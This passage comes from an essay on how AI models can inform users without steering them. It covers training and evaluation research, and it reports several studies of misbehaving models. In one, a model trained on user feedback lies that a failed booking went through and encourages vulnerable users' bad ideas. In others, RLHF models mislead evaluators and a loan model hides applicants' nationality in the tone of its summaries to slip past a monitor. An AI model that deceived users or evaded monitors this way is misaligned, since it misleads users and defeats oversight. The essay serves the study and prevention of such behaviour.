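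The case for holding back on that second question is largely about power. The opinion results from Wu and colleagues suggest that people move towards whichever side an assistant takes. In the British experiments, the most persuasive settings shifted the views of initial opponents by an estimated 26 points. If one company's model gave its opinion on immigration, unprompted, to everyone who mentioned the subject, the company would have political influence that nobody had voted to give it. Another argument applies to moral questions. The philosopher Alison Hills argued in 2009 that someone who accepts a moral view on another person's word may not understand why it is right, and that this understanding is much of what makes moral judgement valuable.

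But a neutral answer can also misinform people, by suggesting that experts are evenly divided when they aren't. In 2004 Maxwell and Jules Boykoff reported that 53% of a sample of American newspaper articles on global warming gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes, although scientists overwhelmingly attributed the warming to humans. Derek Koehler found in 2016 that reading the views of one expert from each side made people worse at judging how much experts agreed, even when they were also shown how many experts held each view.

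Someone also has to decide which topics count as contested, and that decision tends to reflect the politics of the time. A neutral assistant in 1910 would have presented both sides on whether women should vote. This is a good reason not to treat neutrality as a guarantee of fairness, but a weaker reason to let assistants take sides, since many developers in 1910 would have opposed women's suffrage. A fair case for each side would probably have served readers better than the developer's confident opinion.

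A designer could reasonably have an assistant keep its views on values to itself but state facts plainly, including those inconvenient for either party. The assistant should treat a few moral questions the way it treats facts. A balanced view of slavery, for example, would mislead people about how much can be said for it. On other questions of value, the assistant can explain what each side cares about and say that it is withholding its own view, so that the user doesn't take its silence to mean the two sides are equally strong.

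### Whether to mention it, and how

Even when an assistant is right, it needs a further reason to interrupt, such as a mistake that affects what the user asked for. If the quiz were about pop music, the remark about NASA wouldn't affect the task, and the assistant could let it pass as long as it wrote nothing that implied agreement. But a quiz about the 1960s will probably have a question on the Moon, and the user would then have a wrong answer on his sheet in front of a room full of people.

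An assistant should be more willing to correct a mistake when it is dangerous. If someone asking for a soup recipe mentions that antibiotics cure colds and that they've been taking some left over from last year, the assistant should correct them even though they only asked for a recipe.

When correcting a user, the assistant should state a settled fact plainly. Saying "Some people would question that" about the Moon landings is inaccurate because it presents a settled fact as disputed. Such hedging is also easy to misread. In the experiment on detail and confidence, people misidentified the AI's side in about 10% of cases, and they were more likely to move away from its position when it hedged. Emphatic phrases add nothing a user can check. The plain style was also the most persuasive, but the assistant should use it here because it matches the evidence. On an uncertain question, the assistant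 should hedge, even though fewer people will be convinced.

One or two facts that address the person's reason for a mistaken belief are usually more useful than a list of everything that supports the correction. Someone writing a quiz can't check 22 claims, and the accuracy results suggest that several would be wrong. The dialogues about Trump and Kirk did better than fixed lists of facts, perhaps because the model could respond to what people had said. If the assistant doesn't know the person's reason, it can just offer to explain.

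### What to do when the user declines

In Nautilus, the researcher Oktar describes "functional" beliefs, which tie someone to a family, a religion or a political group, so that giving them up harms them socially. He wouldn't expect information alone to change these beliefs much. An assistant can't see that harm and won't share it, which is a good reason to accept a user's refusal the first time.

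If a user declines a correction, the assistant should return to the task without a parting argument, but it shouldn't take the correction back. Saying "You could be right" would be a small lie, and if the user repeats his claim, the assistant should give the same answer more briefly. It can return to the subject if he asks about it, or if a new request depends on the mistake. Suppose he later wants a worksheet for his daughter's class that says NASA filmed the moon landings in a studio. The pupils haven't declined the correction, so the assistant should say that the worksheet would teach them something false.

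Other users want an argument. OpenAI's rules allow the assistant to persuade on request, and a user who writes "Change my mind" has given it permission to continue until they tell it to stop. The debates with GPT-4o suggest that such a user may get a weak opponent. An assistant that has agreed to argue should concede good points, but hold its position when the user has only repeated themselves or told a moving story.

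The sceptic might instead ask for the strongest case that NASA faked the landings. The assistant can write one, but the conspiracy experiments show that even mostly true claims can raise belief in something false. The assistant should therefore label the case as one-sided and follow it with the main replies. In those experiments, an immediate correction more than reversed the increase in belief, though the researchers didn't test whether a correction weeks later would work as well.

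### The Moon-landing conversation in two versions

Bold type again marks the words that make the difference. In the informing version, the assistant writes the ten questions and adds a note underneath:

> **The answer to question 4 is Neil Armstrong**, because the Moon landings did happen. The flag moved because the astronauts were twisting its pole, and with no air to slow it down, it kept swinging. **I can go through more of the evidence if you're interested, or swap the question.**

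The note is there because the mistake affects the answer sheet. It deals with the flag, which was his reason, and gives him an easy way to avoid the subject.

Suppose he takes up the offer and says that the flag is one thing, but NASA also lost the original tapes. The assistant replies:

> **You're right about the tapes.** NASA concluded in 2009 that it had probably erased and reused the original Apollo 11 tapes, though copies of the broadcast survive. The case for the landings doesn't depend on those tapes. Astronauts brought back 382 kg of rock, which scientists in many countries have studied, while Soviet robots brought back about 300 grams. The laser reflectors on the Moon are **weaker evidence, because Soviet robots left some too**. In 2021 an Indian spacecraft photographed the Apollo 11 site, **so you don't have to rely on NASA for everything**.

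This message has a clear conclusion. But the assistant also confirms the fact that helps the user's side and discounts a popular argument for its own, which someone who only wanted to win would not do.

He writes back that he still isn't convinced and would like to finish the quiz. The assistant stops here:

> **Sure.** I've replaced question 4 with one about the Beatles.

In the steering version, the assistant responds to his first message like this:

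> **About 400,000 people worked on Apollo. Do you really think they all lied?** Astronauts brought back 382 kg of rock, and scientists still bounce lasers off the reflectors they left behind. The Soviet Union had every reason to expose a fake and never did. Three astronauts died in a fire while preparing for these missions, and **calling it a hoax insults their families**. **Can we agree that the landings were real before we start on the quiz?**

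The message's factual claims are true and its point about the Soviet Union is good, so a grader who counted accurate claims would give it high marks. But it never mentions the flag, the one thing he had noticed, so he learns nothing about it. It uses the reflectors as evidence without saying that robots could have put them there. The argument about the 400,000 people is weaker than it looks, since most of them built parts and couldn't have known about a fake. Bringing up the fire makes it shameful to disagree, and the last sentence requires him to agree before he gets his quiz.

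He may well type "fine, they were real" to get his questions, but he would have no better reason than before to believe in the landings. In the informing version, he left unconvinced, but he knows why the flag moved and what happened to the tapes, and he can look up the Indian photographs if he gets curious.

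## Training a model to explain without steering

Training can produce the steering version of the Moon-landing reply even if the developer never wanted it. If the reward depends on whether people like or accept an answer, a model can earn it by being right or by seeming right, and training will favour whichever is easier.

### How approval trains steering in

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how little training this takes. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. The model talked to simulated users, who gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After each round, the researchers retrained the model on the ratings and collected new conversations.

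In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs down when it admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying and talked people out of their trips instead. A user who had decided against New York because of the weather, for example, would not complain about a missing ticket.

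In another setting, users talked about problems such as drug use as if to a therapist, and only 2% of them rewarded the model for encouraging bad ideas. The model learned to recognise those users from details about their character, and it encouraged their bad ideas while giving everyone else sensible advice. A developer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none of these vulnerable users.

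The researchers also trained a version of the model on a mix of users, 10% of them vulnerable, and had it write out its reasoning. It almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning may not show what produced an answer, but a model's stated concern for the user is poor evidence that it isn't steering them.

These users were simulated, and the researchers call one of their settings unrealistic. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested real people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually rewards a model based on a second model's predictions of human ratings. Wen and colleagues used it to train one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. They trained another to write programs, and rewarded it for passing two simple tests because human evaluators mostly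 relied on simple tests. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer and ten minutes to judge a program.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Reading questions, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
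| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely rose. The question-answering models had become better at picking out supporting passages, inventing statistics and arguing consistently for the wrong option. The programs had become harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few tests of their own, which incorrect programs often passed.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correctness alone. These models gave more correct answers and misled people far less. But the reward did not depend on their explanations, which on the reading questions were unconvincing and often left evaluators unsure. This is a serious weakness in an assistant that has to warn and teach.

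These models are all small and now old, but a similar problem has since appeared in a product. In May 2025 OpenAI said that the GPT-4o update it had withdrawn for sycophancy included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Also in 2025, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues proposed showing raters a simulation of what follows from the advice before they score it. This would expose the false booking, because the rater would see the traveller arrive without a ticket. It works less well for the warfarin user, because a rater who sees that the frightening message prevented a bleed and the accurate one didn't may well prefer the frightening one.

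### Grading the message

The simplest fix is to remove the user's reaction from the reward. For each training conversation, a pharmacist or teacher lists the points a good reply should make and the errors it should avoid. A grading model checks each reply against the list, and training favours replies with higher totals. In 2025 Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI trained models with such checklists and got better results on a medical benchmark than when they trained with a single overall score that a model gave each answer.

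An assistant trained this way is no longer rewarded for frightening the warfarin user, but it can learn to satisfy the list without helping the reader. For example, it might get credit for mentioning paracetamol in a subordinate clause after four sentences on bleeding. Wen and colleagues' programming model similarly learned to pass simple tests with programs that failed harder ones. Developers can make such shortcuts less likely to succeed by varying the graders and by checking some replies against points left off the training list.

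Training a model to be correct can also leave readers too confident. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a version of Llama 2 to write paragraphs that contained the right answers to trivia questions. People who relied on those paragraphs were right about 60% of the time but almost certain of their answers, because the model's mistakes sounded as certain as its facts.

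### Scoring what a reader would predict

Band and colleagues instead rewarded the model for how well a reader could predict the answer after reading its paragraph. They first taught the model, Llama 2, to express doubt by fine-tuning it on paragraphs that included confidence levels. To make each one, they sampled several paragraphs on the same subject and had another model merge them, matching the confidence in each claim to how often it appeared. A claim in nine samples out of ten would get about 90%.

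The reinforcement learning stage started with a trivia question, such as which classic book has a boy hiding in a barrel of apples, and its known answer.

1. The model writes a paragraph on the subject.
2. An artificial reader, built from two small models, extracts the possible answers from the paragraph and assigns each a probability.
3. The reward is the logarithm of the probability on the correct answer.

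If the paragraph leads the reader to put 75% on *Treasure Island*, the reward is ln 0.75, or about −0.29. If the reader puts only 15% on it, the reward is about −1.90. The informative speaker is scored the same way, except that here a program replaces the listener.

The method also worked with human readers, whom the researchers told to ignore what they already knew. Their accuracy was 60.1%, about the same as with the model trained only on correct answers, but the average gap between their confidence and accuracy fell from 40 percentage points to 12. The gap also shrank on biographies, which the model had never trained on, but only to 27 points.

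The model can exploit quirks of the artificial reader, so Band and colleagues penalised it for drifting too far from where it started. It can also make vaguer claims, which are easier to get right, and the researchers attribute part of its better accuracy on biographies to this. Someone also has to choose the questions, which can be as one-sided as a checklist.

Most later work has scored models' stated confidence and left out the reader. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that rewarding only correctness encourages guessing, because a model that admits ignorance earns nothing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) pairs that reward with a proper scoring rule for the model's confidence. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and the model loses the squared gap between its confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A model with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.09 points if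 it states 30% confidence, and −0.27 if it states 90%.

*ConfTuner* (2025) proves a similar guarantee for a method that trains a model to choose the right confidence figure, and *LoVeC* (2025) has the model rate each sentence of a long answer from 0 to 10. *RL-ARC* (October 2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning. These rewards give the model no incentive to influence what a listener does, but they also don't measure whether the listener has understood. A reader could easily misread "I'm 90% sure this combination is risky" as meaning that 90% of people who take both drugs will bleed.

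### The same machinery with a different target

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, also trained a model on a simulated listener's beliefs, but they wanted it to persuade. Their listener is a language model with a hidden psychological profile, such as a strong dislike of pressure. After each of the listener's replies, the training program privately asks it three yes-or-no questions, including whether it is "more open to what is being proposed" than before. The persuader gets a reward for every increase in the probability of "yes". It also gets 3 points if the listener accepts the proposal in the end and loses 3 if the listener refuses, with an adjustment based on another model's rating of how well the persuader argued.

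A persuader with only 4 billion parameters, trained with the belief questions, won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios. The best version trained without those questions won it in 35.8%, and Claude Haiku 4.5, with instructions but no special training, in 25.8%. The trained persuader also did better than the untrained ones with two listeners that weren't used in its training. All the listeners were programs, so its effect on people is unknown.

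Doubling the weight on the belief questions cut acceptance to 30% at best. The listener became just as receptive, but the persuader got it to commit less often.

Band and colleagues reward a model when a listener's belief matches the answer, while Liu and colleagues reward it when the belief moves towards the proposal. A developer could switch between these aims by changing a few lines of the reward. The conversations may look alike at first. The trained persuader opened roughly 80% of conversations with a question about the listener's concerns, as a good tutor might. Anyone who wants to know what a model learned to do should therefore check the reward as well as the transcripts.

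Liu and colleagues suggest also asking the listener whether it feels pressured, and penalising the persuader if the answer is yes, though they didn't test this. This would probably reduce badgering, but it wouldn't stop a friendly persuader from leaving out the facts that count against its proposal.

### Rewarding a student's later success

Training a tutor seems to require a reward that depends on how well the learner does, because a correct explanation may teach nothing. In 2025 David Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter maths tutor on conversations with a simulated student. After each conversation the student tried the problem alone several times, and the tutor's reward was the share of attempts that succeeded. Other models read the conversation and penalised the tutor if it had given away the answer or taught badly.

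The penalty matters because giving the answer is the quickest way to raise the student's score. In an invented example, a student succeeds 95% of the time after hearing the answer and 70% of the time after good hints. The tutor gets a higher reward for giving the answer unless the penalty is at least 0.25. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues varied the penalty and found this trade-off between students' success and leaked answers. With a suitable penalty, their small tutor performed about as well as larger commercial models, including Google's LearnLM.

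A tutor can avoid the penalty by hinting so heavily that only one answer is left, as in the question that begins "Since gravity accelerates everything equally". Retesting the student on the same problem can't detect this, so the reward in the falling-objects lesson should depend on a transfer question, such as the one about the two skydivers.

The simulated student is a weak point too. A language model playing a confused teenager was trained on a lot of physics, so it may appear to learn from a hint that would baffle a real teenager. Developers can use simulated students for the thousands of practice conversations that training needs, but they should choose the final version of the assistant by how well real students do a week later.

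### Approving each step before its results are known

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a message gets credit for everything that follows it, so an assistant can learn to flatter someone in its first reply because flattered users rate its tenth reply more highly. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes a way to remove that incentive.

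| Method | What training maximises at each step |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Immediate reward + expected later rewards |
| MONA | Immediate reward + an overseer's approval of the step |

The overseer can approve a step because it seems likely to help later, but the approval must not depend on what actually happens. The agent then has no "instrumental control incentive" (Everitt and colleagues' term) over anything after the current step.

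One of their experiments closely resembles selective emphasis. A model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to approve the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

Under ordinary training, the model learned to pass on an applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When her application listed her as Welsh, the summary was favorable and cited her "very low debt-to-income ratio". When it listed her as English, the summary was unfavorable and cited "very little disposable income", though the figures were the same. The monitor didn't detect a problem. The model trained with MONA didn't learn to do this, and its decisions stayed the same when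 the researchers changed the nationality.

When the researchers then based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary, the coded summaries came back. For an assistant, this means that whoever approves the warfarin warning shouldn't know whether the user stopped taking ibuprofen. It is also a reason to be wary of Liang and colleagues' suggestion to show raters simulated outcomes.

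MONA can't prevent steering within a single reply. An alarming warning or a flattering answer is one step, and the model is still rewarded if it impresses the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and in January 2025 they didn't recommend MONA for the AI systems of the time, partly because it can stop a model from finding good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. It seems most useful for assistants that talk to the same person for months, where a model might otherwise learn to slant its answers gradually for a later reward.

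### Training on written rules and contrasting examples

A developer can also write the rule down and train the model to follow it. In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model criticise and revise its own replies using a list of principles. A model then chose which of two replies better followed the principles, and those choices supplied the reward. The team reported that the resulting assistant was harmless without being evasive. In 2024 OpenAI reported that teaching models the text of its safety policies and training them to reason about it before answering reduced both harmful replies and needless refusals.

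A rule against steering needs examples, because a model can learn little about how to word a warning from "don't emphasise selectively" alone. A developer can show it pairs of replies to the same message and train it to prefer one reply in each pair. One pair could contain the informative warning about warfarin and the frightening one, and another could contain the informative warning and the vague one.

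A model can easily learn the wrong lesson from these pairs. The informative warning is more than twice as long as the frightening one, so the model might learn only that longer is better. It might also learn to always sound calm. The set therefore needs short informative replies, long steering ones, and cases where urgency is right, such as a user on warfarin who is vomiting blood. The graders are another weak point. Williams and colleagues gave one of their filtering models a set of written principles, and it did not clearly outperform the filters with simpler instructions.

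Training examples can also change a model's behaviour on subjects they never mention. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 1,000 persuasive arguments about harmless topics, after removing the deceptive ones. They then had simulated users express doubt about various claims and counted how often the model argued for those claims without being asked to persuade anyone.

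| Kind of claim | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% |
| Harmless opinions | 59% | 72% |
| Weakening human control of AI | 25% | 33% |
| Controversial issues | 78% | 77% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% |

The researchers also tried changing the model's internal activity while it wrote, without retraining it. This technique is called activation steering, but it is unrelated to steering users. Pushing the model towards traits such as sycophancy, or towards persuasion, had no consistent effect.

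Chang and colleagues tested one small model and one set of arguments, and they counted attempts to persuade, not successes. Still, a company that fine-tunes an assistant to recommend shoes should check whether the training changed what it says about unrelated topics such as vaccines. The result also matters for OpenAI's rule that a user may ask to be persuaded. A model trained on examples in which a user says "Change my mind" probably also needs examples in which a user mentions the same view without asking for an argument, and the assistant doesn't give one.

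### How a penalty on influence overshoots

A developer might try to prevent steering by deducting points whenever a reply changes what the user believes. The model's safest way to avoid the penalty would be to say nothing, and if it had to answer, it could hedge. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, hedged answers changed people's beliefs less than plain ones did, so the penalty would reward hedging even when the facts are clear. The model could also present a settled question as a dispute, because readers who hear that experts disagree have little reason to change their minds.

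A penalty for leaving out material points has the opposite effect. Four replies to the warfarin user show how the two interact. The material points are the danger, its rough size, a safer painkiller and the signs of a bleed. The true risk is again 20%, and the user's initial estimate is 2%. The hedging reply names both drugs but says that doctors disagree about them. The figures in both tables are illustrative.

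| What the reply does | Silence | Hedging | Informing | Alarmism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the user stops taking ibuprofen | 10% | 30% | 90% | 98% |
| Change in the user's estimate of the risk, in percentage points | 0 | 6 | 18 | 58 |
| Material points left out | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Misleading statements | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Each row of the next table is a different reward, and the highest score in the row shows which reply training would favour.

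| Weights | Silence | Hedging | Informing | Alarmism | Best-paid reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 if the user stops | 1.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 9.8 | Alarmism |
| −1 per 10 points of belief change | 0 | −0.6 | −1.8 | −5.8 | Silence |
| −1 per 10 points of belief change, −0.5 per omission | −2.0 | −1.6 | −1.8 | −6.8 | Hedging |
| −1 per 10 points of belief change, −1 per omission | −4.0 | −2.6 | −1.8 | −7.8 | Informing |
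| −1 per omission, −2 per misleading statement | −4.0 | −4.0 | 0 | −6.0 | Informing |
| The same, and +100 if the user stops | 6.0 | 26.0 | 90.0 | 92.0 | Alarmism |

When the developer penalises both influence and omission, the result depends on the relative size of the two penalties. If the penalty for moving the user's estimate by ten points is 1, the model scores best by staying silent when the omission penalty is below 0.3, by hedging when it is between 0.3 and 0.6, and by informing the user only when it is above 0.6.

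A balance that works here can fail when the true risk is higher. If it were 60%, an accurate warning would have to move the user's estimate by 58 points and would lose 5.8, while silence would still lose only 4 at the weights in the fourth row. A penalty on belief change therefore discourages accurate warnings most when the user is most mistaken and most needs them.

The fifth row avoids this by penalising misleading statements instead of influence. An accurate and complete warning is then not penalised, however much it influences the user. The developer has to settle the list of material points before seeing any replies, and include the points that favour taking the ibuprofen. Otherwise the omission penalty will itself reward one-sided warnings.

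The assistant also needs a reason not to warn everybody. For a user who takes only ibuprofen and can do so safely, none of the four points is material, so silence and an accurate but needless message about warfarin would both score zero. Subtracting 1 from the score for any interruption would make silence the better choice. When the warfarin warning is needed, it would still score 3 higher than silence.

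In the last row, a large bonus for the outcome outweighs the other penalties. Frightening the user makes them only 8 percentage points more likely to stop, but once the bonus exceeds 75 points, that increase adds more to the average score than the 6 points lost for alarmism. If the grader catches only half of the misleading statements, a bonus of just over 50 points is enough. A developer who wants fewer bleeds would do better to leave the outcome out of the reward and track it separately. If the results are disappointing, someone can then rewrite the warning without teaching the model to frighten people.

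## Testing whether a model informs or steers

Developers still have to test how an assistant trained this way behaves. A test can measure what the model tries to do, what happens to the user's belief, or whether the belief changed in an acceptable way, and these measurements can give different results. A tester who measured only effects would pass the frightening warfarin message if the user shrugged it off, even though the assistant tried to steer. The same tester would flag the accurate warning if it changed the user's belief a great deal, although that change is acceptable.

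### Tactics and changed minds

Google DeepMind measured both the tactics its Gemini 3 Pro model used and the model's effects on people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their position on a public policy, how to split money between two investment funds, or which of two food supplements to take. They then either chatted with the model for at least five rounds or read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards they rated their position again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

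The researchers always gave the model the covert goal of winning the person over to one side. In one version they also told it to use manipulative tactics, and in the other they told it not to deceive people or invent information. A second model searched the public-policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had told the first model to use them, and in 8.8% when they hadn't.

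Using more tactics didn't reliably change more minds. On public policy, both versions were more persuasive than the cards, and the two versions didn't differ significantly. In finance, the version told to manipulate strengthened more people's existing views but didn't reverse significantly more of them. In health, it reversed more views than the other version did, and the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening views.

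People moved less towards the model's side in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more where it disparaged other people. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when people were already resisting.

The 8.8% comes from a model with a covert goal, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary assistant uses these tactics. The list of tactics also leaves out selective emphasis, so a model that described every weakness of the risky fund and none of the safe fund's could score zero. The cards were one-sided too, so the experiments didn't compare the model with balanced information.

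A smaller trial, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), did include a neutral assistant. It gave 233 people hypothetical decisions, each with one good option and three harmful ones. On emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases after talking to the neutral assistant and in 42.3% after talking to one with a hidden objective. The rate was about the same (41.5%) when the assistant with the hidden objective was also given a set of psychological tactics.

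Most people didn't notice the steering. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% of those who talked to the assistant with only a hidden objective still described it as helpful. So developers can't rely on user satisfaction to detect steering, and counting known tactics may also miss much of it.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) tests whether automated manipulation detectors can estimate how far a belief moved. Its dataset, PUPPET, contains conversations between GPT-4o and 1,035 people in Britain and the United States, who each picked an everyday question such as "Should I start investing?" In some conversations GPT-4o had a harmful hidden incentive, such as getting the person to invest more even at high risk, and in others it had a prosocial incentive or none. People rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

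The researchers then ran detection prompts from four earlier projects on the transcripts. Scores from nearly all the detectors were almost uncorrelated with the size of the belief change. The best detector, a rating of overall persuasiveness from 1 to 5, had a correlation of 0.137, which would account for about 2% of the variation.

Honest advice changes beliefs too, so this is less damning than it sounds. Shen and colleagues point out that spotting manipulative language and predicting belief change are different tasks. It would be a mistake to use a detector's score as a measure of harm.

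Models did better when asked to predict each person's new rating directly, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46, but their predictions were still off by 14 to 17 points on average. That is accurate enough to help a developer choose which conversations to study with real people, but not accurate enough to replace those studies.

### Public deliberation as a standard

A tester who measures how far a belief moved needs a separate way to judge whether it should have moved. For the warfarin user, the tester can compare the new belief with the actual risk, but no such figure exists for whether a country should reform its taxes.

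In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose using *deliberative polls* as the standard. In these polls, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and survey them again after they have discussed the issues in small groups and questioned competing experts. This is probably as close as anyone has come in practice to the semi-ideal conditions in Tarsney's test, and people can accept the procedure without agreeing on which way opinion should move.

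The experiment used 65 proposals from four American polls, on topics from voting rules to the design of chatbots. Of the 4,088 participants, three-quarters discussed a topic with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and the rest chatted about travel. The discussions tended to move average opinion on a proposal in the same direction it had moved in the original poll. The travel conversations showed no such pattern. The six models had very similar effects.

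But the polls had also brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, by 0.31 points on average, which the AI conversations did not do. Individual opinions became slightly more spread out after the AI conversations, though not significantly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might explain the difference, but they didn't test this.

Hewitt and colleagues also raise several objections to their own standard. Somebody has to choose the briefing materials, and the procedure comes from a Western liberal tradition. Polls go out of date, which is why they left out immigration. A model might also give people a better argument than any they would have heard at the poll, and then score lower because it moved their opinions the opposite way from the poll. They advise against training models on the benchmark, since a model could produce the same opinions as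 the poll by quite different means.

A model can also match a poll's average effect while moving individual people very differently. Suppose a poll moves everybody 1 point towards a carbon tax. A model that moves half its users 5 points towards the tax and the other half 3 points away from it has the same average effect. Correlation also doesn't measure the size of the shifts, so a model that moved every opinion three times as far as the polls did would score just as well. The benchmark is therefore more useful for flagging possible problems than for grading models. If a model moves people in the opposite direction from the poll on a question where its developer stands to gain, somebody should read the conversations.

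### Tests of what models do

Researchers can't ethically test whether a chatbot can talk real people into terrorism. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how often models try to persuade, whether or not they succeed. Its Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE) prompts a model to persuade a user of one of 600 statements, which range from harmless opinions to calls for mass murder. GPT-4o plays the user, who initially disagrees, and also judges whether each of the model's messages is an attempt to persuade. Another model identifies refusals.

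Many models that refused to help with a crime would still try to talk someone else into it. On the 100 most extreme statements, GPT-4o attempted persuasion 59 times, but it refused every direct request for help with the same acts. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) reports newer scores.

| Model | Attempts on the most extreme statements |
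|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Near zero |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning setting | About 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning setting | About 25% |

The developers have since released newer models, so these scores mainly show that the problem is fixable and that a later version can undo the fix. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 still refused only 15–20% of the time on conspiracy theories and on statements about weakening human control of AI.

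APE measures whether a model follows an instruction to persuade. It can't show whether an assistant steers people without being asked, and it doesn't distinguish fair arguments from tricks. Every model argued for the harmless statements, as it should have.

HumanAgencyBench, which Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues published in 2025, covers more of what an ordinary assistant does. It uses simulated requests to score six kinds of behaviour, including correcting misinformation, encouraging learning and avoiding manipulation of the user's values. Anthropic's models had the best overall scores but the worst scores for avoiding value manipulation, which is the result most relevant to steering.

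Developers also test their own models for political bias. In October 2025 OpenAI described a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from different political positions. The test checks for five faults, including "asymmetric coverage", which is close to selective emphasis. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed signs of political bias. But most of those replies had nothing to do with politics, so the figure is weak evidence of how ChatGPT answers political questions.

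In November 2025 Anthropic published a test of 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay supporting one party's health policy and one for the same essay supporting the other party's. The test measured whether the two replies were equally helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. A Claude model did the grading, although Anthropic also checked the results with other graders.

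Comparing replies in pairs can reveal a slant that nobody would notice in a single essay. But equal treatment is the right standard only if both sides have an equally good case. If a model wrote one essay arguing that the Moon landings happened and another, equally confident, arguing that they were faked, it would score perfectly on even-handedness, but the second essay would misinform its readers.

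Developers can also look for harm in real conversations. In January 2026, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported using a model to screen about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that a conversation could distort the user's beliefs. They found severe potential for distortion in roughly one conversation in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 10 million conversations a day would have about 7,700 of these. Transcripts rarely show what users believed before or after the conversation, so the study measured the potential for distortion more than actual distortion.

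### A two-sided test

Most of these tests check whether a model pushes too hard. To also catch a model that holds back too much, a developer needs cases where staying silent counts as a failure. The developer also needs *paired-case tests*, which run a model on two cases that differ only in whose interest is at stake or which side is right, and compare the replies.

1. Collect cases in which the user needs a fact they haven't asked for, such as the warfarin user planning a hike. Give each one a twin in which the fact doesn't apply, such as a hiker who takes only ibuprofen and can do so safely.
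2. Collect cases in which the operator (the company that deploys the assistant) or the model itself has a stake, such as a question about whether to cancel a subscription to the assistant. Give each one a twin with the stake reversed.
3. Have outside experts list the material points for every case before anyone sees a reply, including points that favour each side.
4. Run each case many times and replace company names in the replies with neutral labels. Graders then mark which points each reply covers, how accurately, and how prominently.
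5. Report the results for telling and for steering separately.

Suppose an online shop's assistant compares two travel insurance policies, Alder and Birch, and the shop sells Birch. Experts have listed five drawbacks of each policy. The assistant may say only true things and still name four of Alder's drawbacks but one of Birch's, a gap of 4/5 − 1/5 = 0.6 in the share of drawbacks named.

But Birch's drawbacks might be less well known. To find out, the tester changes one line of the assistant's instructions so that the shop now sells Alder.

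| Assistant | Who sells what | Alder's drawbacks named | Birch's drawbacks named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either one | The shop sells Birch | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| One that favours its operator | The shop sells Alder | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| One that misses obscure drawbacks | The shop sells Alder | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The tester should measure what share of a policy's drawbacks the assistant names, and how much that share falls when the policy is the operator's own. For the assistant that favours its operator, the share falls from 0.8 to 0.2 for both policies, so the operator's stake accounts for a drop of 0.6. For the other assistant, the share stays the same, although its advice about Birch is poor whoever sells the policy.

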